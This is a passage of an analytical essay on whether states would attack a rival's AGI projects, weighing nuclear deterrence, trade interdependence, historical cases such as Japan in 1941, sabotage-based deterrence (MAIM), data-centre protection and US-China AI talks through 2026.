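Fearon's argument is about what AGI could do, but leaders will act on what they believe it can do. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the usual arguments against striking first are weaker for AI. During the Cold War, the superpowers had many years to develop the idea of mutual destruction, set up military contacts and agree on confidence-building measures. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, or leaders could believe it had.

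Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the fear that AI will find submarines and mobile missiles or make missile defense airtight. They give Fearon's reply, but add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Two of the three had written earlier, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that the "mere impression" that a rival can find nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence. Geist has taken both sides of this question. In 2018 he co-wrote a RAND paper which, according to *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), identified the danger as AI encouraging people to take apocalyptic risks.

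Leaders could misjudge AI for a while. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that new technologies often go through "hype periods" in which people think they work better than they do. Later, people may trust them less than they should. A government would be most likely to overestimate the threat to its submarines if it learned during a hype period that its rival was using AI to hunt them.

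If Chinese leaders came to believe that American AGI would be able to destroy their nuclear forces in two years, they would have a stronger motive to attack now. But an attack would be no less likely to bring nuclear retaliation, because the American arsenal already works. They would have to risk nuclear destruction now to avoid losing their deterrent later. They also have safer choices, such as building more missiles, sending more submarines to sea, dispersing their mobile missile launchers and keeping warheads on their missiles.

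Governments have usually responded to threats to their nuclear deterrents by strengthening their arsenals rather than attacking. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* recalls that in 2006 two leading scholars, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, warned that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. They had calculated that an American surprise attack might destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. Russia and China did not respond by attacking the United States. Russia worked on weapons like Poseidon, and China roughly tripled its arsenal over the next twenty years.

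The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view from Fearon and points out that planners have long considered nuclear attacks meant to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. But in 1961 planners had a far better opportunity for such an attack than any country has now, and none took place. Fearon thinks that even a leader who believed the odds of success had improved would be unlikely to deliberately try one, because the leader couldn't test those odds and the attack would seem worth the risk in few situations.

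The more serious difficulty is that submarines and silos take years to build. If AI progress were as fast as Brundage fears, a government would have to rely on measures that take days, such as putting its missiles on alert. These measures make accidents more likely. Kristensen and Korda warn that leaders who keep many warheads in silos may feel pressure in a crisis to launch before losing them. Russia and the United States together already keep about 2,100 warheads on high alert, and China is moving toward a similar posture.

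A government might also hand more of the launch decision to machines. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Experts disagree about whether it was ever fully in service. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in these systems still mostly does support work, such as maintenance and training. If Horowitz is right, a state that lost confidence in its deterrent would be more likely to use AI for more than support work. That could lead to an accidental nuclear war, rather than the deliberate preventive war that Brundage describes.

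### What nuclear threats cannot prevent

A state with AGI might ruin its rival without conquering it, by taking over its export markets, damaging its economy through cyberattacks or turning its people against their government. A threat of nuclear retaliation for most of these would sound like a bluff, since no leader would invite the destruction of their own capital over lost exports.

Fearon argues that a country can resist coercion on vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. This works against a clear demand, such as an order to surrender territory, but less well against pressure that grows slowly. The Soviet Union's tens of thousands of nuclear warheads did not keep it from falling apart in 1991. Chinese leaders have studied that collapse closely and often accuse Western governments of trying to subvert Communist rule, so a rival's AI propaganda might worry them more than its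 drones.

Fearon expects propaganda and subversion to be among the worst effects of AGI. He thinks they would likely increase distrust and division rather than produce obedience to whoever owns the AI, and that both governments and small groups or individuals would use these tools. China can also respond by controlling what its citizens read online, an option the Soviet Union lacked in its last years.

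This objection shows that nuclear weapons do not bring w0 down to zero, but it gives less reason to attack than it may seem to. Propaganda does not require AGI, and a war would leave the rival free to continue it with the models it already has. In the inequality, w1 would be almost as high as w0, so even a small risk of nuclear war would outweigh the gain from attacking. A government might reason differently if it thought AGI could persuade nearly anyone of anything. Fearon concedes that little could be done about that ability once a rival had it, which is also the best argument for stopping the rival from getting it.

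### Attacks below the nuclear threshold

Nuclear weapons have not deterred every attack on the states that have them. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Iran has fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to hit air bases deep inside Russia, destroying some of its nuclear-capable bombers. The SIPRI (2026) yearbook lists India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, among the states that fought each other in 2025. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

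This record could somewhat reassure a government planning to attack a rival's data centers. Few people work in a data center, so an attack might kill very few. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller is certain that subtle, limited or ambiguous attacks below some threshold would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. A cyberattack that looked like an accident would be one example.

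A small attack of this kind would only slightly slow a rival with many data centers. Mueller points out that crippling the American AI industry with physical attacks would take more than a few small strikes that caused few casualties. The table uses invented numbers to apply the decision test to a government that puts its danger at 40%.

| Option | Chance of ruin | Added chance of nuclear war | Other costs | Total |
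|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Bomb most of the rival's data centers | 20% | 25% | 4% | 49% |
| Secretly sabotage some of them | 35% | 1% | 1% | 37% |

The large attack would do the most to stop the rival, but it is the worst choice. Sabotage is slightly better than waiting, so nuclear weapons would not deter it. But if this government repeated the sabotage ten times, the combined nuclear risk would be about 10% (1 − 0.99^10). A government that put its danger at only 5% would not choose sabotage, since it would lower that danger by less than one point and add two points of risk and cost.

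The large attack looks this bad only because its nuclear risk is 25%. At 10% it would come to 34% and become the best option, so the judgment depends heavily on how large an attack the rival would answer with nuclear weapons. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack on its infrastructure, but it did not say how large the attack would have to be. This vagueness is partly deliberate. Mueller notes that a precise red line lets an enemy safely go right up to it, and that leaders like to keep their options open.

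Uncertainty about how much damage would provoke nuclear retaliation deters cautious governments from attacks close to that threshold. But a reckless government may assume the threshold is higher than it is, and Mueller doubts that even the country under attack would know its own threshold in advance. An American president might be sure that losing three data centers was no reason for nuclear war, and feel differently after losing thirty.

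## What war would cost economies that depend on each other

A war over AGI would do great economic damage even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. American and Chinese companies trade hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year, and fighting would stop much of that trade. In the inequality, this loss is part of c, the costs of attacking other than nuclear war. People have hoped for more than a century that the prospect of such losses would keep great powers at peace, and the record is mixed.

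### Why trade might prevent war

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable. Wealth had come to depend on credit and commerce across borders, so a German general who looted the Bank of England would bring down German banks and merchants too. Angell thought war had become futile, and he wrote the book because he feared that governments had not noticed. *Desperate Measures* (2020) describes him as arguing that economic integration had made war unthinkable, a common misreading.

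According to *Desperate Measures*, most modern studies of trade between pairs of countries find that it modestly deters war between them, usually because each side would lose a trading partner. Scholars dispute the finding, partly because enemies often keep trading during a war.

Each side's potential losses may also offset the deterrent effect of the other's, because a government can press its rival harder in a crisis if the rival has a lot to lose from war. Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, treats a crisis as a contest of resolve and asks whether the possible loss of trade prevents conflict. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the net effect could be indeterminate. For a government considering an attack on a rival's data centers, trade raises c, but it may also lower q, because a rival with a lot to lose might choose not to escalate.

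War would hurt some groups in each country more than others, and those groups may lobby for peace. In 1914, as war approached, the governor of the Bank of England begged the chancellor, David Lloyd George, to keep Britain out. But some companies gain when foreign competitors disappear, so businesses do not always argue for good relations.

Financial markets might also help prevent war by letting leaders show resolve. If a leader threatens war and investors start selling, continuing despite the losses shows the other side that the threat is serious, and the two can settle without fighting. Dafoe and Kelsey (2014), in *Observing the capitalist peace*, looked for this in the six cases where it was most likely to appear. They read press reports and government documents to see whether the people involved had inferred resolve from market losses. They concluded that such signals might operate in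 major conflicts but probably explain little of the link between open capital markets and peace.

Evidence for that link comes from statistical work by the political scientist Erik Gartzke and others. In 2007 Gartzke compared pairs of countries year by year over several decades of the Cold War to estimate what made a pair more likely to get into a military dispute, from a threat of force up to a war. He scored each country on how freely it let money cross its borders and used the score of the less open country in each pair. Disputes were less common between rich countries, countries with open financial markets and countries with similar foreign policies. Once he took these factors into account, the usual finding that democracies rarely fight each other disappeared.

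If peace does not depend on democracy, that is good news, because China is not a democracy. But China tightly controls the movement of capital, so the United States and China would score badly as a pair on the measure that mattered most to Gartzke. The pattern also comes from hundreds of pairs of countries, most of which had little reason to fight, so it is weak evidence about two great powers that both think the future balance of power is at stake.

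### Expected trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks leaders care less about their current trade than about the trade they expect in the future. A state that expects good trade has a reason to keep the peace, but a state that depends on a rival and expects it to cut off trade may decide to fight while it is still strong.

McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, debated the theory with Copeland, who explained it with an example. Two countries each have an economy of 100 units. Trade raises one to 110, but its industries come to rely on foreign materials, so it would fall to 85 if the other stopped trading. Its dependence is therefore 25 units, the 10 it gained plus the 15 it would fall below its starting point. Its partner, which would fall from 107 to 95, has a dependence of only 12. The more dependent country could eventually get back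 to 100, but by then its rivals might have reached 120 or 130.

Copeland studied 40 periods of crisis or war between 1790 and 1991 and reported support for his theory in about 87% of them. In the same roundtable, Benjamin Fordham objected that Copeland looked only at periods that ended in a crisis or war, leaving out cases such as the long peace between Britain and the United States after 1896. If trade helped keep that peace, Copeland's method would miss it. Gartzke found the evidence impressive but thought ambiguities in the theory and method made the conclusions less clear. Leaders' expectations are also hard to measure, so it is easy to decide after a war that they must have been pessimistic. Japan in 1941 is Copeland's strongest case because its leaders recorded what they expected.

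### Japan in 1941

Japan invaded China in 1937 and was still fighting there in 1941. It imported about 90% of its oil, and 75% to 80% of that came from the United States. Nakagawa shows that Japan's trade with the United States generally grew until 1940, so the volume of trade was little indication that the two countries would go to war.

The United States tightened its restrictions on exports to Japan in steps. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), it restricted aviation fuel and some scrap iron in July 1940, all scrap iron in September, steel products in December, and copper the following month. Japanese leaders still hoped to get oil peacefully from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, but talks with the Dutch broke down in June 1941. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*, the Japanese navy had made only an extremely rough study of total war with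 the United States and Britain by March 1941.

In July Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, within reach of the Dutch oil fields. President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets on July 26. He meant to let some oil through and described the freeze as a "noose around Japan's neck" that he could tighten now and then. He had said that cutting off the oil completely would push Japan into attacking the Dutch East Indies. But Japanese buyers needed permits from the State and Treasury departments, where officials who wanted a tougher policy refused every request. Roosevelt found out in August and did not reverse them.

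Historians disagree about how deliberate the embargo was. Lehmann (2009) argues that it was purposeful and part of a longer American strategy. Copeland thinks Roosevelt kept it in place to draw Japan south, because a Japan with plenty of oil would have attacked the Soviet Union while the Soviets were fighting Hitler. Record considers Roosevelt's reasons unclear.

The freeze, together with British and Dutch measures, cut off between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade. Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it went to war. On September 6 the planning chief, Teiichi Suzuki, told a conference attended by the emperor that the stocks would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilian use. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, predicted that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it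 "just sat tight".

Japan also tried to negotiate. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a day-by-day chronology, shows that Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe asked to meet Roosevelt in August. In late September the military asked for an October 15 deadline for the talks. JACAR, a Japanese archive, records that on October 12 the foreign minister still saw room for agreement. Konoe resigned four days later and Tojo replaced him. According to JACAR's *The 7th Imperial Conference*, the government approved two proposals on November 5, the second with more concessions. The United States rejected both. It wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and withdraw from China and Indochina. On December 1 the Japanese government decided on war.

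Japanese leaders knew they were likely to lose a long war. American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, warned against starting a war with "so little chance of success". The leaders hoped a bloody fight from island to island would exhaust the Americans and lead to a compromise.

In the inequality, the embargo had removed most of the economic loss from c, because Japan could no longer lose its trade with the United States by attacking. It had also raised w0, since Japan expected to weaken every month. Japan's leaders treated losing an empire in China as national ruin, though it wasn't. Fordham notes that assassinations and other pressures had helped produce a group of leaders who would not compromise on Japan's status as a great power. Different leaders might have accepted the American terms.

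Record concludes that Japanese aggression was the root cause of the war, but that economic sanctions can amount to an act of war. The lesson about sanctions applies to an AGI race only if what one side withholds is as essential as oil was to Japan.

### European trade before 1914

The standard counterexample to Angell is the First World War, which began four years after *The Great Illusion* was published and set Germany against two of its major trading partners, Britain and Russia. In 1913 Britain was Germany's largest export market, and Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports. London insurers covered much of the German merchant fleet, even though the Royal Navy would try to sink or capture those ships in a war.

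The First World War showed that heavy trade doesn't make war between great powers impossible. Trade may still discourage war, because the same countries had gone through several earlier crises without fighting. During the dispute over Morocco in 1911, investors pulled money out of Germany and the Berlin stock exchange fell sharply. Germany settled, although historians disagree about how much the panic influenced that decision. In July 1914, markets hardly reacted until the last week of the month, too late for anyone to learn much from them.

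Norman Angell was right that the First World War would ruin victors as well as losers. German leaders underestimated its cost because they expected a short war. Trade with Russia could not have reassured them much, because it was helping to pay for the Russian army they feared.

### What the United States and China would lose

The United States and China now trade much less than they did. The table uses American government figures.

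| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| American imports of Chinese goods | $439 billion (2024) | $308 billion (2025) |
| American exports of goods to China | $143 billion (2024) | $106 billion (2025) |
| China's share of American goods imports | 22% (2017) | 9% (2025) |
| Chinese holdings of US government bonds | $1.3 trillion (2013) | About $700 billion (late 2025) |

Goods trade between the United States and China came to $415 billion in 2025, or about 1.4% of the American economy. The real figure is higher because some Chinese goods reach the United States through countries such as Vietnam and Mexico.

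China's holdings of US government bonds give Washington more leverage than they give Beijing. China could sell the bonds and push up American interest rates, but it would lose money on the sale. In a war, the United States could freeze any bonds China hadn't sold. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia kept fighting, so losing foreign assets doesn't necessarily stop a government that has already decided on war.

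The most important dependence does not show up in trade totals. China mines well over half of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, and refines about 90% of them. American companies imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024, but carmakers, weapons makers and chipmakers cannot easily do without them. In Copeland's terms, the gain from this trade is tiny, but the cost of adjusting to its loss is very large. China depends in a similar way on foreign chips, chipmaking machines and chip-design software.

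### The chip and rare-earth dispute of 2025

In April 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised tariffs on American goods to 125%. China also began to require export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. In the same month the United States restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits.

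The two governments agreed in May to cut tariffs for 90 days, but rare earths still reached American factories slowly. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets. The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software, aircraft engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. After talks in London in June, China promised to speed up its licenses and the United States lifted these restrictions. In July the United States also agreed to allow sales of the H20 chip again, though China then discouraged its companies from buying it.

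The autumn round was worse. On September 29 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklists. On October 9 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff the next day, and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell 2.7%. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, China suspended its October rules and the United States suspended its ownership rule, both for a year.

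Both governments had found that they could hurt each other, and both retreated. They suspended their newest rules until November 10, 2026, without repealing them, and China's April licensing system stayed in place. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced agreement on trade and on their AI talks.

This is encouraging, but it comes from a trade war in which neither government thought its survival was at stake. Both also responded by trying to depend less on the other. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, and China has been investing heavily in its own chips. According to Fordham, Copeland calls this process a "trade-security spiral", in which each side's efforts to become safer make the other expect less trade. If both countries succeed, war would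 cost each of them less.

### What AI changes

The AI industry relies on a supply chain that crosses the Pacific. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and factories in East Asia make them with Dutch machines that need rare-earth magnets. The rare-earth export rules that China announced in October 2025 called for case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. A war would probably break this supply chain and slow AI development in both the United States and China.

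That could be part of the purpose of attacking, though a sceptic would count it as a cost. If the attacker is behind and wants to stop the leader, it may welcome a chip shortage that hurts the leader more. The damage then belongs on the left side of the inequality, because it lowers w1.

American investors also have an unusual amount of money in AI. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after DeepSeek's new model alarmed investors. By the end of that year, seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500. Bombing data centers would cause much larger losses. The prospect of such losses gives an American president a strong reason to avoid a war that might bring retaliation against data centers, but it restrains China much less, because most of the losses would be American.

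AGI might also let a country do without its rival's trade. A country whose AI could design substitutes for rare-earth magnets, and run the factories to make them, would have less to lose from a war. It would still need mines, refineries and power plants, which take years to build. During those years its rival could hurt it by cutting off trade, but would know that this leverage was temporary.

Copeland's theory treats such a moment as dangerous. Chinese leaders might expect an American AGI to make Chinese goods unnecessary, which would let Washington cut China off at no cost to itself. The country leading in AGI could calm this fear by sharing the benefits. OscarD thinks other countries would much prefer a share of the wealth from superintelligence to risking a nuclear war, if the leading country could guarantee that share.

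American limits on chip sales are today's closest parallel to the oil embargo on Japan. But China can run its ships, farms and factories without Nvidia's best chips, it makes weaker chips itself, and Washington has not demanded that China give up territory in exchange for lifting the limits. Chinese leaders would see a chip ban the way Tojo saw the loss of oil only if they believed that their country's survival depended on reaching AGI.

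### How economic loss compares with nuclear risk

Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, would cut China's output by almost 17% in the first year and America's by almost 7%. Losses of this size would be terrible, but countries have survived worse. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but the country remained independent and democratic.

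Suppose leaders think a severe depression is a twentieth as bad as national ruin, so that c is 5%, and that an attack would halve the danger they face. The table shows the lowest estimate of w0, the chance of ruin from waiting, at which they would find an attack attractive. It uses the exact nuclear term, q × (1 − w1).

| Economic loss (c) | Risk of nuclear war (q) | Attack is attractive if w0 is above |
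|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 10% |
| 15% | 0% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% |
| 5% | 25% | 48% |
| 15% | 25% | 64% |

With no nuclear risk, the prospect of a depression would deter a government that put the danger it faced at 5%, but not one that put it at 40%. Even tripling the economic loss would not deter the second government, whereas a 25% risk of nuclear war would. This comparison assumes that a depression is a twentieth as bad as ruin, but few leaders who feared conquest would rate it much worse. Between nuclear powers, the risk of nuclear war (q) is therefore usually a stronger restraint than economic loss, at least for attacks large enough to risk nuclear retaliation.

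Economic loss matters more when the nuclear risk is small. A limited strike on a few data centers might carry only a 1% or 2% chance of nuclear war, but it could still end most trade between the two countries and cause a stock market crash. A government considering such a strike would then have more to fear from the economic damage than from nuclear retaliation, so it would have good reason to look for a way to slow its rival without ending their trade.

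## What states can do instead of attacking

A government that fears a rival's AGI can spend more on its own AI, restrict what the rival can buy, copy the rival's models, sabotage them, protect its own laboratories, find allies or negotiate. According to the substitution argument, leaders weigh an attack against all of these measures, and war makes sense only if it would leave the country better off than the best combination of them. Even measures that don't work well can therefore be preferable to war.

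For the frightened government in the earlier example, the choice is close. It put its total risk at 29% if it attacked and 27% if it relied on export controls and espionage. If it came to believe that those measures would leave it with a 30% chance of ruin instead of 25%, their total risk would rise to 32% and it would attack. A calmer government's choice doesn't depend on how well the measures work, because simply waiting is already better than war.

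The argument is weakest when a government expects its rival to win within weeks, because spending, export controls, alliances and talks take months or years to have much effect. The government could still try sabotage, though that is itself a form of preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja, defending MAIM in AI Frontiers, suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

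### Spending more

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the American government created NASA, spent more on science education and sped up its missile programs. Many Americans feared they were falling behind, but their government competed harder instead of attacking.

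Competing harder can push a rival to do the same. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. In the model, countries are more likely to accelerate if the value of being first outweighs the risks of hurrying. If the risks outweigh that value, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

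A simpler example with invented numbers shows how both countries can end up worse off. Suppose the first country to reach AGI gains 100 and the other gains 40. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first and an expected gain of 70. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 70%, but each country that accelerates makes AGI more dangerous, which lowers both countries' gains by 10.

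| | Rival keeps the baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the baseline pace | 70 | 48 |
| Accelerate | 72 | 50 |

Each country does better by 2 if it accelerates, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 each instead of 70. If the country that came second gained 60 instead of 40, each would do better by 2 if it kept the baseline pace, and neither would accelerate. A leader could therefore slow the race by sharing the benefits of AGI.

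Like the RAND model, the example leaves out the option of attacking. Spending probably makes an attack less tempting, since a country investing heavily can hope to catch up. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) argues that a resilient country could fall behind early and still pull ahead later. A government that believed this would not see coming second as ruinous.

### Copying the leader

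The first Soviet atomic bomb closely copied the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki, because spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on the design. Historians usually estimate that spying let Stalin end the American nuclear monopoly a year or two sooner, without having to fight.

AI offers similar opportunities for theft and copying. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets while he was secretly involved with Chinese firms. Chinese companies also learn a great deal through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, so a determined government could probably take much more.

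American companies have strong reasons to prevent China from stealing their models, but doing so would remove one of China's best alternatives to attacking. Leaving models unprotected would be a poor way to keep the peace, because terrorists and criminals could steal them too. A government that wants both security and stability could protect its laboratories better while giving rivals some other access to the benefits of AI.

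### Export controls and alliances

In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. The ban depends on allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls on other chipmaking equipment in 2023.

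American export controls have probably slowed China. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has a 13-month advantage in computing power, but some of that comes from the greater wealth of American companies, and China makes up for about half of it through distillation. The controls may therefore be responsible for a delay of only a few months. But Israel and the United States delayed Iran's nuclear program by only about half a year when they bombed it in June 2025, and Iran retaliated with missiles, which China has not done in response to the controls.

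The chip export controls have gaps. President Trump has allowed sales of some fairly powerful chips, Chinese companies can rent computers abroad, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions scrutiny of alleged smuggling of top-end AI chips. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless.

A more serious objection is that export controls lower w0, the chance of ruin from waiting, for the United States but raise it for China. The effect on China is probably small so far, but it would grow if China's leaders came to see AGI as Japan's leaders saw oil in 1941.

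Alliances can frighten a rival in the same way. Britain responded to Germany's rise by settling its disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. German leaders saw this as encirclement, which added to the fears that led them to risk war in 1914. But allies can also reassure a rival. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that a multinational AI project that excluded China might still worry Beijing less than a purely American one if American allies seemed likely to have a moderating influence.

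### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the most developed proposal for replacing war with sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that no great power would let a rival seek sole control of superintelligence. They expect a threatened power to spy on the rival's project, then secretly degrade its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centers. If every government expects this, they argue, none will seek sole control. They think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that this standoff already exists.

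Hendrycks and Khoja give the most detail on what should provoke sabotage. They want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers. Governments would discuss what they would tolerate, signal discomfort through gradually stronger measures, and agree on inspections. The saboteur could stay anonymous, because the prospect of losing a project deters a government no matter who is responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something safer.

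Critics at RAND doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr, citing an article he wrote with Rehman and Mueller, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks a state might reach superintelligence before its rival could act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clear red line and a credible threat.

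Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja report the objection that a government that gives up its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 units, trying to build it takes 5 units of resources, and giving up is worth nothing. If sabotage only destroys the project, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage is more than 95% likely to succeed. That threshold falls to 79% if the saboteur also does 20 units of damage to the rest of the economy, and to 48% if it does 100. To deter a determined rival, a government would have to threaten much more than the rival's AI industry, and a threat like that looks more like war.

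Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful if it failed to deter. The rival would have to divert resources to protecting its project, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These are reasonable points, but a refusal that made a government certain of its rival's hostility would also make that government more likely to attack.

They also compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. Five months after they published this comparison, the United States and Israel began their second, much larger war with Iran. Iran had no nuclear weapons and the war had other aims, but the case is some evidence against the idea that repeated preventive attacks produce stability.

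### Whether to protect data centers

Mueller divides the ways of averting a preventive attack into protecting AI projects, threatening to respond, and reassuring the rival. Protection includes defending data centers, concealing them, hardening them against damage, and spreading the work over many sites. Protection does not depend on the rival believing any promise or threat, since the defences already exist. But the defending country pays for them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected.

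Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies heavily on protection. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to retaliate, so there is no need to fire first. Frelinger and Mueller apply lessons from the superpowers' nuclear rivalry to AI. They recommend that the United States build a resilient AI industry and counters to AI-enabled weapons, which would make an attack on it less effective and a rival's breakthrough less dangerous. The strategy is not designed to win or slow the race. It might leave w0 lower for the United States even if China got ahead.

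MAIM's supporters want almost the opposite. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because deterrence by sabotage works only if the projects stay vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

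The table compares these views using invented numbers. In this example, a government puts its danger at 40% if it waits, and an open strike carries a 10% risk of nuclear war. Each entry is the government's total risk and losses for one option.

| Option | Rival unprotected | Rival protected against sabotage only | Rival protected against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Sabotage | 37% | 42% | 42% |
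| Bomb | 39% | 39% | 50% |

Sabotage is the best option against an unprotected rival. If the rival protects itself only against sabotage, bombing becomes the best option, which is the danger that *Against racing to AGI* describes. If the rival also spreads its work over so many sites that bombing would achieve little, waiting is best. Protection can therefore make war more likely while it is incomplete, even if it makes war less likely once it is complete. A country could reduce this interim risk by dispersing its data centers before it makes its software much harder to attack.

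Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that countries can protect themselves so well, because the largest data centers are too big and produce too much heat to hide easily underground. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively. Both views may be right if training the most advanced models requires a few enormous sites while the rest of the industry is spread widely.

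### Threats and reassurance

A country that cannot protect everything can threaten to retaliate. Mueller thinks a threat to destroy the attacker's AI projects in return would often be too weak, because a country that is losing the race might accept an exchange "in which it trades its rook for an opponent's queen". The threat would have to cover other things the attacker values, as in the example about MAIM. Threats also work poorly against attackers who expect to stay anonymous, so Mueller recommends investing in the ability to trace attacks.

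Reassurance makes not attacking more attractive. Mueller thinks reassurance between the United States and China would be difficult at present, but notes that the leaders of both will probably change before AGI arrives. He mentions joint development, exchanges of technology and greater openness about American intentions as options. Rewards work best if they continue over time and stop when the other side misbehaves, because a country can break a promise once it has everything it wanted.

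Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he also recommends better intelligence, continued investment in AI and preparing society for accidents and attacks. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

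The three approaches can interfere with one another. Mueller notes that a country cannot fully protect its projects and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion but strengthen its ability to attack. And a rival that traces preventive action back to a country may conclude that the country is preparing for war.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

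The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as mostly preparatory. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. But in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

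The talks resumed in 2026. Trump visited China from May 13 to 15 (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026). The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for the first such talks under Trump. On September 21, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides had discussed AI during trade consultations. Days later, at their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

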